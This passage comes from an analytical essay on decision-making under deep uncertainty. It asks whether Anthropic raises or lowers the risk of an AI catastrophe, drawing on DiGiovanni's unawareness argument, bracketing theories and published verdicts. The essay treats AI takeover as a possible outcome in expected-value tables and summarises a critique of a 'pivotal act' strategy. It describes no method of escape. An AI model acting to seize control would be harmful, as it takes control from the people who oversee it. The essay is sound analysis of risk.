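| Relatively malevolent humans settle space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.0 | 0.0000 |
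| **Total** | **0** | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

The arithmetic is right, and the switching value for the benevolent human future is 1.42. In case B, the programme makes an AI takeover less likely but still does harm, because the futures that replace the takeover are worth less than the takeover.

Many readers will reject case B because it values a future led by benevolent humans below one led by AIs that seized control. DiGiovanni includes it because both descriptions are coarse. Humans might permanently settle their values after much less reflection than an AI would, or be worse at cooperating. Someone who finds this far-fetched can set a higher minimum value for the human future, but would need to defend a minimum above 1.42 to keep the total positive with the other inputs in this example.

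### What changes if the question is only about catastrophe

DiGiovanni says that a good intervention has to meet two requirements. *Outcome robustness* means that reaching the target would make the world better. *Implementation robustness* means that the intervention moves the world towards the target without side effects that outweigh the gain. In both cases above, the programme reduces the chance of an AI takeover, but the cases differ on whether that is good. The programme could also fail on implementation, for instance if better control methods made AI companies complacent, or if its effect on the race led to a war fought with new weapons.

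Net effect on risk, as defined at the start, covers only the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. The value of each future does not enter the calculation, so outcome robustness is not needed. By this measure, the programme has the same effect in both cases in the table, lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points.

Implementation robustness remains a problem. DiGiovanni's full range for the programme's effect on the chance of a takeover runs from −2 to +1 percentage points, so on his guesses the sign is undetermined even for the narrower question. This part of the argument also fits Anthropic best, because the people in the dispute about the company almost all accept that an AI takeover would be bad but disagree about whether one more careful lab makes it less likely.

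DiGiovanni's end states don't quite match the definition of an AI catastrophe. His "everything else" category includes futures in which an AI kills everyone and never settles space, as well as futures in which the AI race provokes a war. Anyone using his figures to estimate a lab's net effect would have to separate out the cases in that category that AI caused.

Narrowing the question also makes the third premise less secure. How rival companies and legislators respond to a lab is a question about people, not about the values of distant civilisations, and observers can check some of the answers within a few years. DiGiovanni would reply that the familiarity of the mechanisms matters more than the number of years, and that nobody has experience of shaping the goals of a superintelligent AI. This seems right about the last steps by which a lab affects risk, but much less so about the first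 ones, such as how rivals and legislators respond.

### Attempts to work around unawareness

The simplest response is to assume that unknown effects cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni objects that this assumption fails once somebody discovers a new effect, because the discovery is also evidence about the effects still unknown. Someone who learns that a lab's promises may have delayed a law should perhaps think worse of its other overlooked effects too, but it is unclear how much worse. Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary, called this "great news", since anyone who knows which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and it is unclear how to combine it.

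The symmetry could hold now even if a discovery would break it, just as a coin can be fair even though it will land on one side. DiGiovanni's stronger point is that people have already made many such discoveries, some of which make interventions look better and others worse. People are therefore no longer wholly ignorant of the unlisted effects, and they have no reason to think that the discoveries balance exactly.

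Extrapolating from the known effects to the unknown ones can mislead, because the list of known effects may be biased. Defenders of extrapolation can reply that they don't know the direction of the bias, so they should expect none on average. DiGiovanni regards this as the assumption that unknown effects cancel out, applied to biases instead of effects.

Others extrapolate from history, arguing that an altruist in 1800 would probably have done well to promote peace and careful reflection, although nobody then could have foreseen the next two centuries. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence that such strategies work despite unforeseen events. He thinks it is little evidence about the whole future of the universe, where quite different mechanisms may determine how well things go. His objection is somewhat weaker if the question is only whether a catastrophe happens in the coming decades.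 However, the 1800 case includes no example of a company trying to make a technology safer by building it.

One defence of simple rules of thumb is that an argument with many steps has many places to go wrong. The effect it predicts is therefore less likely than a direct one, so one might ignore long chains. DiGiovanni replies that long chains may be individually unlikely but collectively important. Suppose each effect has three further effects and each extra step halves the credence. If direct effects have a total weight of 1, two-step effects have 1.5 and three-step effects have 2.25. If each effect had only one further effect, the weights would fall to 0.5 and 0.25, and ignoring long chains would work well. Nobody knows which pattern fits an AI lab. Simple arguments about Anthropic also conflict. "Put careful people in charge of dangerous technology" and "don't build what you think might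 kill everyone" are about equally short, so preferring shorter arguments doesn't decide between them.

Another strategy is to focus on events that could soon fix the course of the future permanently, such as human extinction or a permanent AI takeover. These seem close enough to foresee, and their effects last. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest approaches in theory, but thinks that people can't steer such events precisely enough. In one of his examples, an intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from an AI takeover to a future under benevolent humans, and one point from a takeover to a future under malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is better than a takeover by 0.05 units and the malevolent one is worse by 1 unit (these values are invented), expected value changes by 0.10 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.005 units. The effect on catastrophe risk is still clear,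 because the intervention lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 11 points.

Finally, people could leave the hard decisions to successors who know more, and build up money, knowledge or influence for them. DiGiovanni separates ambitious versions of this plan, such as gaining influence over how companies develop AI, from modest ones, such as saving money and doing research while sharing it selectively. Anthropic's approach is clearly one of the ambitious versions. Its influence depends on staying near the frontier, so trying to gain that influence has most of the side effects that people already dispute.

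DiGiovanni's case against the modest version is less convincing. He suggests that others might imitate someone who saves, and so miss an urgent opportunity, or that research might steer the researcher towards a worse project. Both could happen, but a funder who studies the race for a year and keeps the results private has few obvious ways to make a catastrophe more likely, apart from the delay. DiGiovanni concedes that such worries may look like nitpicking, but he believes they only look small because people give intended effects too much weight.

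### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, asked for responses to DiGiovanni's argument. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) invited entrants to attack a premise or the inference, or to accept the conclusion and explain what an altruist should do next. The prizes included up to $50,000 for an entry good enough to change the debate.

The organisers received 76 essays but didn't award that prize. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and he credits another, Jesse Clifton, with key points in the argument. The third judge, Andreas Mogensen, reached a similar conclusion in his argument about charities.

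Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Thornley argues that even someone who accepts imprecise credences can rule out some acts on the basis of their consequences. The half-size lab described earlier shows how. It was never the best option at any credence between 0.4 and 0.6, but maximality still permitted it. Now add a fourth option, in which a coin flip decides between the full-size lab and no lab:

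| Credence in a speed-up | Half-size lab | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.12 | +0.10 |

The coin flip leaves risk 0.02 points lower than the half-size lab does at every credence, so concern for consequences does justify preferring it. Under standard assumptions, if an act isn't best under any of the credence functions, some random mixture of acts beats it. If this is right, DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong as stated.

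Clifton found this a neat argument but raised several doubts. Once the coin has landed, the person has either the full-size lab or no lab, and doesn't prefer either to the half-size lab. It is odd to prefer a gamble when one knows the preference will disappear whatever the outcome. Clifton also thinks that being best according to one function is a very weak reason to choose an option. Continuing to work for "a relatively responsible AI lab" might be the best choice according to one function and terrible according to another, under which the best choice is to quit and campaign for a pause.

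It is also hard to tell which acts the argument rules out. Thornley proposed comparing an act with slight variants on either side, such as a donation of $5.00 with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. The test would rule out donating $5.00 if no amount of reflection could show that it was better than both. A commenter pointed out that an act can fail to be better than both variants without being worse than either, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. In any case, the argument doesn't help someone choosing between a world with the full-size lab and a world without it, since each is best according to some function.

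Like Lewis, Magnus Vinding objects to maximality because a single dissenting function can block a verdict. His essay shared second prize with one that defends a form of bracketing, which sets aside the consequences one is clueless about. Vinding replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of preference. As Aldred and Tremlett report, one version divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Having no lab is the zero point, so its range has no width. A lab with an expected effect between −0.40 and +0.02 then scores −0.19/0.21, or about −0.9, which is a fairly strong preference for the lab. If the top of the range drops to −0.02, the score becomes about −1.1. The two scores are close, although maximality gives a verdict only in the second case.

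Mogensen wasn't sure how to interpret these degrees, since whether one should prefer one act to another looks like a yes-or-no question. Clifton worried that the ends of people's ranges are so vague that even the degree would be undetermined. Like the midpoint rule, the measure doesn't help when a range is centred on zero.

Toby Crisford's shortlisted entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), argues on pragmatic grounds that if the argument from unawareness is right, people have no good reason to choose any act over another, so they may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni again replies that people have other reasons to act, which matter more if impartial concern for consequences doesn't favor any act.

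*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that DiGiovanni confuses a hard question with an unanswerable one. Someone who hasn't yet reached a view may still form one, whereas cluelessness in the philosophical sense implies that nobody realistically could, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni's position is a little weaker than that. In the discussion under his summary, he says that people are probably clueless about every comparison at present, but might not be with much more evidence and better models of the universe, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve.

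### Where trustworthy guesses end

Richard Ngo argues that everyday decisions have the same defects as decisions about the far future. Someone deciding whether to change jobs has no precise model of the consequences and fails to foresee some of them, but presumably isn't clueless. DiGiovanni replies that the two kinds of decision differ in degree, and that there is a principled threshold: an understanding is too coarse when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

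Jim Buhler doubts that anyone can say where this threshold lies. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), another shortlisted entry, is a story about a train whose stops are decisions. At the first stop, people only have to avoid pressing a button that is certain to kill everyone. Later stops include stopping a superintelligent AI that wants to wipe out humanity, stopping an American nuclear strike on Russia, and persuading the US government to take the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons more seriously. At some point the train enters a country where people's judgements are no better supported than their opposites, but nothing shows the passengers where the border is.

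From the second stop on, the story assumes that human extinction is bad, so outcome robustness is no longer in question. Implementation makes each stop harder than the last. Preventing a disaster that people would probably have survived might leave them less prepared for the next one, just as putting out small forest fires can lead to a larger one. That worry is negligible if a superintelligent AI is about to kill everyone, but more serious for a nuclear war that some people would survive. By the stop where someone is lobbying a government, there are many other worries, such as how rival countries will interpret the new policy. One passenger always gets off before the first realistic decision but can't say exactly where she should get off.

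A border can exist even if it is blurred, and DiGiovanni's threshold explains what it would mean to cross it. But applying the threshold requires judging which ways of filling in the details are reasonable, and that judgement may be as arbitrary as the guess it is supposed to test. Buhler shows that someone who accepts the verdict about the button needs a further argument for each real decision, including each decision about a lab, though he doesn't claim to have found a realistic decision on the safe side of the border.

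Decisions about Anthropic could be ordered by how clear their effect on risk is. If the company removed its filters against questions about biological weapons and changed nothing else, it is hard to think of a plausible way this would lower the risk of catastrophe, and people who work on the problem have had years to look for one. The effect of giving defenders early access to a model that finds security flaws is less clear, and the effect of closing the company is less clear still. Whether its founders should have started it in 2021 is the hardest of these to judge, and a person might reasonably trust their judgement about the filters but not about the founding.

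## Judging by foreseeable effects alone

A natural response to so much doubt is to judge an act only by its foreseeable effects. People may do this for three different reasons. They may think the remote effects cancel out, so ignoring them doesn't change the expected total. They may think the remote effects matter but can't be estimated well enough to improve the decision. Or they may think an effect of unclear direction gives no reason to act either way, so the decision should rest on the other effects, however small.

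A new lab may change who has children, but the possible good and bad results of that cancel out in expectation. Its effects on rivals don't cancel in this way, because people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad ones. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) doubt that the effects cancel even for the decision to get up early. An early riser probably gets more done, and a productive person may have slightly more influence on the future, so an exact balance would be a striking coincidence.

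### When better estimates don't make better decisions

Thorstad and Mogensen separate the question of what to do from the question of how to decide. They imagine Frank, who buys shares in a company because mysterious voices tell him to. On his evidence the shares happen to be the best investment, so he does the right thing but decides badly. Conversely, people who are clueless about the long run often can't tell which act is best, but they may still know a sensible way to decide.

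The sensible way to make a decision depends on the stakes. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide, or use a rough model. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and think only about the short term.

Part of the argument for simple rules, or heuristics, is that thinking takes time. But extra information can also make a prediction worse. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of predicting how many miles a car will last. The make and model help, but adding the driver's weight tends to make the predictions less accurate, because the model starts to fit coincidences in the data. Statisticians divide the error into three parts:

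expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Irreducible error comes from noise that no model can remove. Bias is a tendency to guess too high or too low, and variance measures how much the guesses would change with a different set of data. Suppose a simple model of a lab ignores how rivals respond and is therefore wrong by 0.2 points on average, with a variance of 0.01. Its error, apart from the noise, is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A detailed model has no bias but a variance of 0.09, so its error is 0.09. The simple model predicts better even though it leaves out a real effect. (These numbers are invented.)

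Founding, funding or regulating Anthropic is much more like giving away a billion dollars than like getting out of bed, so Thorstad and Mogensen would advise modeling the long-term effects in detail. Someone choosing a chatbot for an afternoon's work can reasonably ignore the AI race. A person considering a job at the company is somewhere in between, and might rely on people who have studied the question for longer, but those people disagree.

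The lab question also has most of the features that make detailed models unreliable, such as many variables, assumptions that data can't settle and no outcomes to test against. Thorstad and Mogensen think decision-makers with substantial resources can "probably" do better with detailed models anyway, but they don't show it. The evidence for simple rules is no more help here because, like the forecasting records discussed earlier, it comes from predictions that people could check. For example, choosing the player whose name you recognise works quite well for predicting the winners of tennis matches.

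### Two ways to bracket

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) defends the view that unclear effects give no reason for action. Under its proposal, called bracketing, you decide based on the consequences you can assess and set aside those about which you are clueless. Bracketing is a different theory of what people ought to do, not a shortcut for finding the act with the best total consequences, so it would apply even to someone with unlimited time to think.

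As under maximality, you are clueless about which of two acts is better for someone if some of your probability functions give one act the higher expected value for that person and some give it to the other act.

Kollin and colleagues apply this to the choice between the malaria charity and Make-A-Wish. A donation for bednets gives one child 10 units of value, and a granted wish gives another child 1 unit. Future people get 50 units if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. Suppose the credence that they run out is 0.3 to 0.8 after the bednet donation and 0.5 after the wish. (Kollin and colleagues use 0.3 for the wish, but then no function makes bednets better for future people, so the comparison for them isn't really unclear.)

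| Beneficiary | Bednets minus wish |
|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | +10 |
| Child who wants a wish | −1 |
| Future people | −45 to +30 |
| **Everyone** | **−36 to +39** |

If you count everyone, you can't say which donation is better. In *bottom-up bracketing*, you compare the donations for each beneficiary separately, leave out those for whom the comparison is unclear, and add up the rest. This excludes future people but keeps the two children, so the bednet donation is better by 10 − 1 = 9 units.

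*Top-down bracketing* looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear when you add up the effects on all their members. The two children form such a group, and adding future people to it would make the comparison unclear. No other group qualifies, so bednets again rank higher. If several groups qualify, one act ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. If each act is better for some groups, the method doesn't rank them.

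Both methods treat an unclear comparison much like a tie, because a small clear benefit to someone else is enough to settle the decision. Some philosophers object that an unclear comparison isn't a tie, as the sweetening test showed. Kollin and colleagues reply that these philosophers assume what they need to prove, which is that an unclear comparison should still count in the decision.

### A certain loss

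The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a choice between A and B will affect Ann, Ben and Cal, and you have no idea whether some event will happen, so your credence in it covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
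| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ann is better off with A. For Ben and Cal, the better option depends on the event, so bottom-up bracketing drops them and chooses A. But B gives a higher total whether or not the event happens, so choosing A violates statewise dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that is better in every possible state of the world. Top-down bracketing avoids this problem because the total for all three people clearly favors B, so it drops nobody and chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

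### Going round in circles

Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two people. The table shows the difference each choice makes to them, given a credence from 0 to 1 in the event that decides the second person's outcome.

| Comparison | First person | Second person | Both | Bracketing prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +1 | −18 to +8 | −17 to +9 | A |
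| B minus C | +1 | −18 to +10 | −17 to +11 | B |
| C minus A | −2 | +8 to +10 | +6 to +8 | C |

The circle arises because the second person is left out of two comparisons but counted in the one between C and A. When all three options are available at once, Kollin and colleagues suggest ruling out an option only if another option beats it and also beats everything it beats. This rules out none of the three, so you may pick any of them.

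A sequence of offers is more troublesome. Suppose you have A, and someone offers to swap it for A-minus, which is slightly worse for everyone. If you refuse, they will offer you B, and if you refuse that, C. Reasoning backwards, you see that you would take C over A at the last step. Refusing B would therefore leave you with C, and since you prefer B to C, you would take B. So your choice at the start is between A-minus and B. You prefer A-minus, so you accept it, even though you could have kept A by refusing every offer.

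To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues compare whole plans and rule out some of them by their total consequences before applying bracketing. C is better than A in total under every probability function, so a plan that ends with A is ruled out. Taking A-minus is ruled out for the same reason, since you could get C instead. The remaining plans end with B or C, and B is preferred under bracketing. Nobody can then exploit you by selling you something worse than what you had. However, you sometimes act against the ranking of single options, since you end up with B although A-minus ranks above it under bracketing. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing over time.

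### Grouping the effects

DiGiovanni raised a more basic objection himself. A donor might say that bednets save lives and their other effects are unclear. But the donor could equally say that bednets slightly reduce the chance of a future with an astronomical number of happy people, and their other effects are unclear. The first grouping favours the donation and the second opposes it. Unless something makes one grouping right, people can get the answer they want by choosing how to group the effects.

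Kollin and colleagues group effects by beneficiary but leave open what counts as a beneficiary. It could be a person, a short episode in a person's life, or a region of space and time.

People seem the most natural choice, but which people will exist in the future depends on what we do now. Clifton points out that the happy people who would exist only if you chose A form a group that favours A, while those who would exist only under B favour B. Top-down bracketing then gives no verdict. Regions of space and time avoid this problem, because a given region might contain a happy person either way, so it's unclear which option is better there and the region drops out. Unfortunately, as Clifton concedes, regions of space and time don't seem to matter morally, whereas people do.

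### Three replies

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, a pseudonym, 2026) argues for grouping by person and for the version that Kollin and colleagues rejected. On this view, altruists should first ask how each person's whole life would go under each option, and only then add people up. In the example above, Ann has a reason to object to B, while neither Ben nor Cal can say that A would be worse for him. The paper concludes that A is the right choice and that statewise dominance is wrong. This approach also answers the worry about grouping, because the division into persons is fixed before anyone knows the verdict.

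Impartial Partially supports this with an example of infinitely many people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, the list of levels stays the same, even though each person has gained. Looking only at the overall distribution misses the gain. The example is a good reason to keep track of individuals, but, as the essay acknowledges, it doesn't show that we should ignore those whose prospects are unclear.

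This view also runs into trouble if Ben and Cal agree to share whatever they get. Each would then receive 5 units from A and 10 from B, whatever happens. Both would clearly prefer B, so bottom-up bracketing would switch to B, although the totals are unchanged. A defender can reply that the agreement changes each man's prospects, which are what matter on this view. Still, it seems strange for the right choice to depend on a private agreement.

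Clifton, a judge of the 2026 competition, found the essay's case compelling but asked about people who exist only if we choose a certain act. Impartial Partially replied that if someone would suffer terribly, we have a reason not to create them, even though they would have no level of welfare if they never existed. That reason may have no definite strength, in which case either choice can be permissible. Michael St Jules expects that bottom-up bracketing will rarely guide choices in practice unless we can match possible people in one future with counterparts in another.

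Another entrant in the competition sorted consequences by what people are owed. On this view, future people have a claim not to suffer grave harm, but nobody has a claim to be created. The value of creating vast numbers of happy people therefore can't outweigh a claim, so our ignorance about that value no longer matters. We still have a duty not to impose foreseeable catastrophic harm on future people. The entrant thinks this rules out unchecked carbon emissions, because scientists understand how warming harms people. One drawback of the view is that if everyone freely decided to have no more children, the resulting human extinction would wrong nobody.

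This duty would clearly forbid a lab to release a model that it expected to kill many people. It is less helpful for deciding whether the lab should exist, since anyone who says that the lab prevents a catastrophe still has to show that it lowers the risk. A duty not to *impose* harm may also depend on something other than a lab's net effect. Suppose a lab's own models add 0.4 points of risk, but its presence lowers the risk from its rivals by 0.6 points. The net effect is −0.2 points, yet the lab has imposed 0.4 points of risk on everyone, and someone who accepts the duty might object to that.

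DiGiovanni applies bracketing to whole moral views instead of to consequences. Many people are unsure which moral view is right. If their main view is impartial concern for consequences and it gives no verdict, they can set it aside and follow the other views they find plausible. Thorstad and Mogensen note that some rules for imprecise credences would permit a clueless person to skip work and spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park. Bracketing avoids this embarrassing implication because nearly every other moral view forbids it.

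The grouping problem also arises here, in a milder form, because people can divide moral views in more than one way. For example, an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product might have to choose between telling the press and reporting it internally. Virtue ethics could count as one view, or as two views that rank honesty and loyalty differently, and the choice between these groupings can change which options are permissible. The engineer can use this version of bracketing to decide how to act, but it gives no information about the consequences. Similarly, someone could use it to decide whether to work for Anthropic and still have no idea whether the company raises or lowers risk.

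### Bracketing a lab's effects

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people soon over trying to improve the far future, because we are usually more clueless about the far future. They don't discuss AI labs. Someone who brackets still has reason to consider the risk of an AI catastrophe, because a catastrophe in the coming decades would kill or harm people alive now. Those people are easy to identify, but it is unclear whether a lab makes them safer.

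Suppose the invented ledger's total range, −1.7 to +1.7 percentage points, is the range of *expected* effects across a set of probability functions. For someone who would lose 30 years of life in a catastrophe, the lab could then raise or lower life expectancy by up to about 186 days. If its products also bring this person benefits worth 20 days, for instance through better medical advice, the total runs from −166 to +206 days. Because that range still includes both losses and gains, bottom-up bracketing drops this person.

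The theory would exclude almost everyone else alive for the same reason. The main exceptions would be people who will die before a catastrophe could happen, because they benefit from the lab's products and face none of the risk. A theory meant to take everyone's interests into account would therefore judge the lab mainly by its effect on the very old and the very ill.

Other groupings leave different effects in place:

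| Grouping | What probably remains | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole persons | Effects on people who will die before any catastrophe | Is the lab good for those people? |
| Short episodes of people's lives | Product benefits and near-term harms, such as fraud and lost jobs | Is the lab good for people over the next few years? |
| Regions of space and time | Much the same near-term effects, place by place | Is the lab good for people over the next few years? |
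| Channels | Any channel whose direction seems clear | Does that part of the lab's work lower risk? |

These questions are different from whether the lab makes a catastrophe more or less likely. A person who groups effects by episode could reasonably support Anthropic because Claude is useful, but its usefulness wouldn't be evidence for the company's "calculated bet". Likewise, a critic couldn't point to lost jobs to show that Anthropic raises the risk of catastrophe.

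Grouping by channel at least keeps the discussion on risk. In the current ledger, all three ranges include zero, so every channel drops out and bracketing gives no verdict. That changes if someone becomes more confident about one of the channels. In the table, the changed ranges are invented, the range for commitments stays at −0.6 to +0.3, and any combination of values within the ranges is possible.

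| What the person is confident about | Research | Competition | Channels kept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 to +0.2 | −0.1 to +1.2 | None | None |
| Research | −0.8 to −0.1 | −0.1 to +1.2 | Research | Lowers risk |
| Competition | −1.0 to +0.2 | +0.1 to +1.2 | Competition | Raises risk |
| Both | −0.8 to −0.1 | +0.1 to +1.2 | Both | None |

Top-down bracketing gives the same verdicts. The total range includes zero in every row, so the person never knows whether the lab raises or lowers risk overall. Someone who has studied the safety research but knows little about the race reaches a verdict in the lab's favour, but that verdict no longer holds once they learn that competition does raise risk. A lab judged this way would benefit from publishing its safety research and withholding information about how its launches affect rivals.

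The verdict can also change when a person's beliefs stay the same. Suppose the person who is confident only about research splits competition into two narrower channels: rivals hurrying, which raises risk by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and rivals copying safety practices, which lowers it by 0.1 to 0.2. Their sum is still −0.1 to +1.2. But each narrower channel has a clear direction, so both now count. Together with research, they give a range of −0.9 to +1.1, so the person can no longer conclude that the lab lowers risk.

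Bracketing by channel also lacks the moral motivation that made bracketing attractive. A child who needs a bednet gives a donor a reason to help, and it seems wrong to let speculation about future people override that reason. By contrast, a lab's research and its pressure on rivals both change the same people's chance of dying in the same catastrophe, so counting one and ignoring the other serves nobody's interests.

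Bracketing may also discourage people from seeking the evidence they need. Kollin and colleagues admit that their rule for sequences of choices may not always recommend gathering information that would clarify an unclear effect. A funder who supports a lab for its research and has set competition aside might therefore see no reason to fund a study of competition, even though the ledger's sign was most sensitive to it.

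## How published verdicts on Anthropic handle the doubt

People have published overall verdicts on Anthropic despite this doubt, and a few admit how unsure they are. The verdicts differ in the hypothetical world used for comparison and in which judgement decides the result.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judges the company good for the world in expectation but says he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He accepts that his salary and equity could distort his views, and planned to stay financially comfortable even if Anthropic's shares lost value.

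He thinks frontier labs can do some useful things that others can't easily do, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study the most capable models and publish the results, show people alarming behaviour, and support good regulation. He counts its contribution to the race, the speed of progress and risky releases as harms. He thinks the benefits are larger but gives no figure for either side.

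Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important role in that outcome. These beliefs are consistent with his verdict. For example, if the chance of catastrophe were 20.0% with Anthropic and 20.5% without it, the company would be lowering risk even if its own model were the one most likely to cause the disaster.

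He is also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good actions that cost Anthropic little money lower risk by 0.3 points, the costly ones would lower it by another 0.4, and the company's effect on the race raises it by 0.5. Anthropic then lowers expected risk only if it is more than 50% likely to take the costly actions.

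Carlsmith's main test is to imagine today's AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the one without it. He warns that this test may mislead because Anthropic has absorbed many people who care about safety, and they might have done more good spread across governments, non-profits and other companies.

The test also starts from today's landscape, so it says more about closing Anthropic now than about whether anyone should have founded it.

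### The case that speed outweighs everything else

Some critics think the founders of Anthropic did more harm by speeding up AI than any safety work could make up for. They start with OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. When a few dozen chips counted as a lot, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, because he thought a lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before releasing it. Several of Anthropic's future founders also published the scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used. The critics say rivals learned from these laws where to invest.

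The critics reject the defence that someone else would soon have done the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, but its executives didn't commit to training one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies waited too. The critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

That is far more than Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, but Habryka was estimating how much one release sped up powerful AI, while the critics are estimating how much a whole company sped up one kind of product. If other companies could have caught up quickly once they saw the commercial value, a chatbot could arrive years early but powerful AI only months early.

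The critics compare Anthropic with a world in which its founders refused to scale up language models at OpenAI and campaigned against anyone who did. GPT-3 and the early work on RLHF predate Anthropic, so they don't count towards the company's net effect, though GPT-3 is evidence about the founders' judgement. Carlsmith accepts that Amodei's work on the early GPT models sped up the field, but still favours the company. The critics' other main charge, that Anthropic then competed on capabilities, does count towards its net effect and is part of the dispute about competition discussed earlier.

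### Scores per dollar

In one online discussion, someone asked how much each leading AI company helps or harms the future per dollar it spends. One participant's median guess was that if an average company scores −100, Anthropic scores −75, where negative scores mean harm. They thought Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be slightly less likely to kill everyone. They also gave significant credence, though below 50%, to Anthropic being the worst company of all, because its partial attention to safety might create a false sense of security and prevent good regulation.

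A median doesn't give the expected score. If Anthropic has a 60% chance of scoring −75 and a 40% chance of scoring −150, its expected score is −105, which is worse than the average company's. A score per dollar also leaves out how much a company spends. If a company scores −75 per dollar and spends twice as much as the average company, it does 50% more harm in total.

Another participant was uncertain by orders of magnitude but thought all the numbers were negative. A range from −1 to −1,000, for example, covers a factor of a thousand without reaching zero. Anyone who expresses their doubt only as a factor has already decided on the sign. The ledger's range for research, −1.0 to +0.2, can't be written as a factor because it crosses zero.

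### A verdict on the company's strategy

A more recent criticism, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), infers the company's strategy from its behaviour and leaves aside whether Anthropic should exist. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It then plans to pause and use its lead for alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. Finally, it plans to let AI rapidly improve itself, and to gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that makes the world permanently safer.

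CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as deeply flawed but recognizes several strengths. According to CA23, the strategy is one of very few complete plans for reaching lasting safety, and commercial success gives the company influence over policy. CA23 adds that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that its strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misaligned AI were negligible.

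One of CA23's main objections is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month. Suppose that racing to gain the lead raises risk by 1.5 points, and each month of research during it lowers risk by 0.5. The strategy then needs a lead of more than three months to reduce risk, and a one-month lead would leave risk a point higher. But if AI systems did most of the research and made each month four times as productive, a single month would lower risk by 2 points, for a net reduction of half a point. The effect of a lead therefore depends on both its length and how much researchers could do with it, and the second is at least as hard to judge.

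The four verdicts have different subjects:

| Verdict | Compared with | Judgement that decides it | Estimate or range given | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: good in expectation | Today's landscape without Anthropic | A careful lab's special opportunities outweigh its effect on the race | None | Anthropic avoids costly good actions, or its staff would do as much elsewhere |
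| Critics of the founders: harmful | Founders who refuse to scale up AI | Others would not have scaled up soon | At least a few years, for a product like ChatGPT | Evidence that another company was about to do it |
| Score per dollar: harmful, but less than average | Not stated | Extra competition outweighs safer control | Median of −75, with under 50% on being the worst | Evidence that rivals race regardless |
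| CA23: flawed strategy | The same company with a different strategy | The lead will be too short | Under a month of lead | A longer lead, or a negligible risk of misalignment |

The first and last verdicts are compatible, because Anthropic could be better than nothing and still be following a bad plan. The first and third conflict more directly. Carlsmith and the forum participant both expect Anthropic to add competition and to behave better than other labs, but they disagree about which matters more.

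### Whether one lab is safer than another

People who disagree about whether Anthropic's net effect is positive or negative often agree that it is better than some of its competitors. Carlsmith feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some of them. The participant who scored Anthropic at −75 still placed it above the average company, and CA23 thinks its models are obviously better aligned in everyday behaviour than OpenAI's.

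Ranking AI labs is easier than estimating one lab's net effect, which requires imagining a world without that lab. Outsiders can give two companies' models the same tests, read both companies' safety policies and check whether each company kept its promises. The tests cover only today's models, so a good result may not carry over to much more capable ones.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. If making AI safe mainly requires caring about the problem and operating carefully, he thinks Anthropic can probably manage it. If the problem is much harder, the outlook is grim for every lab.

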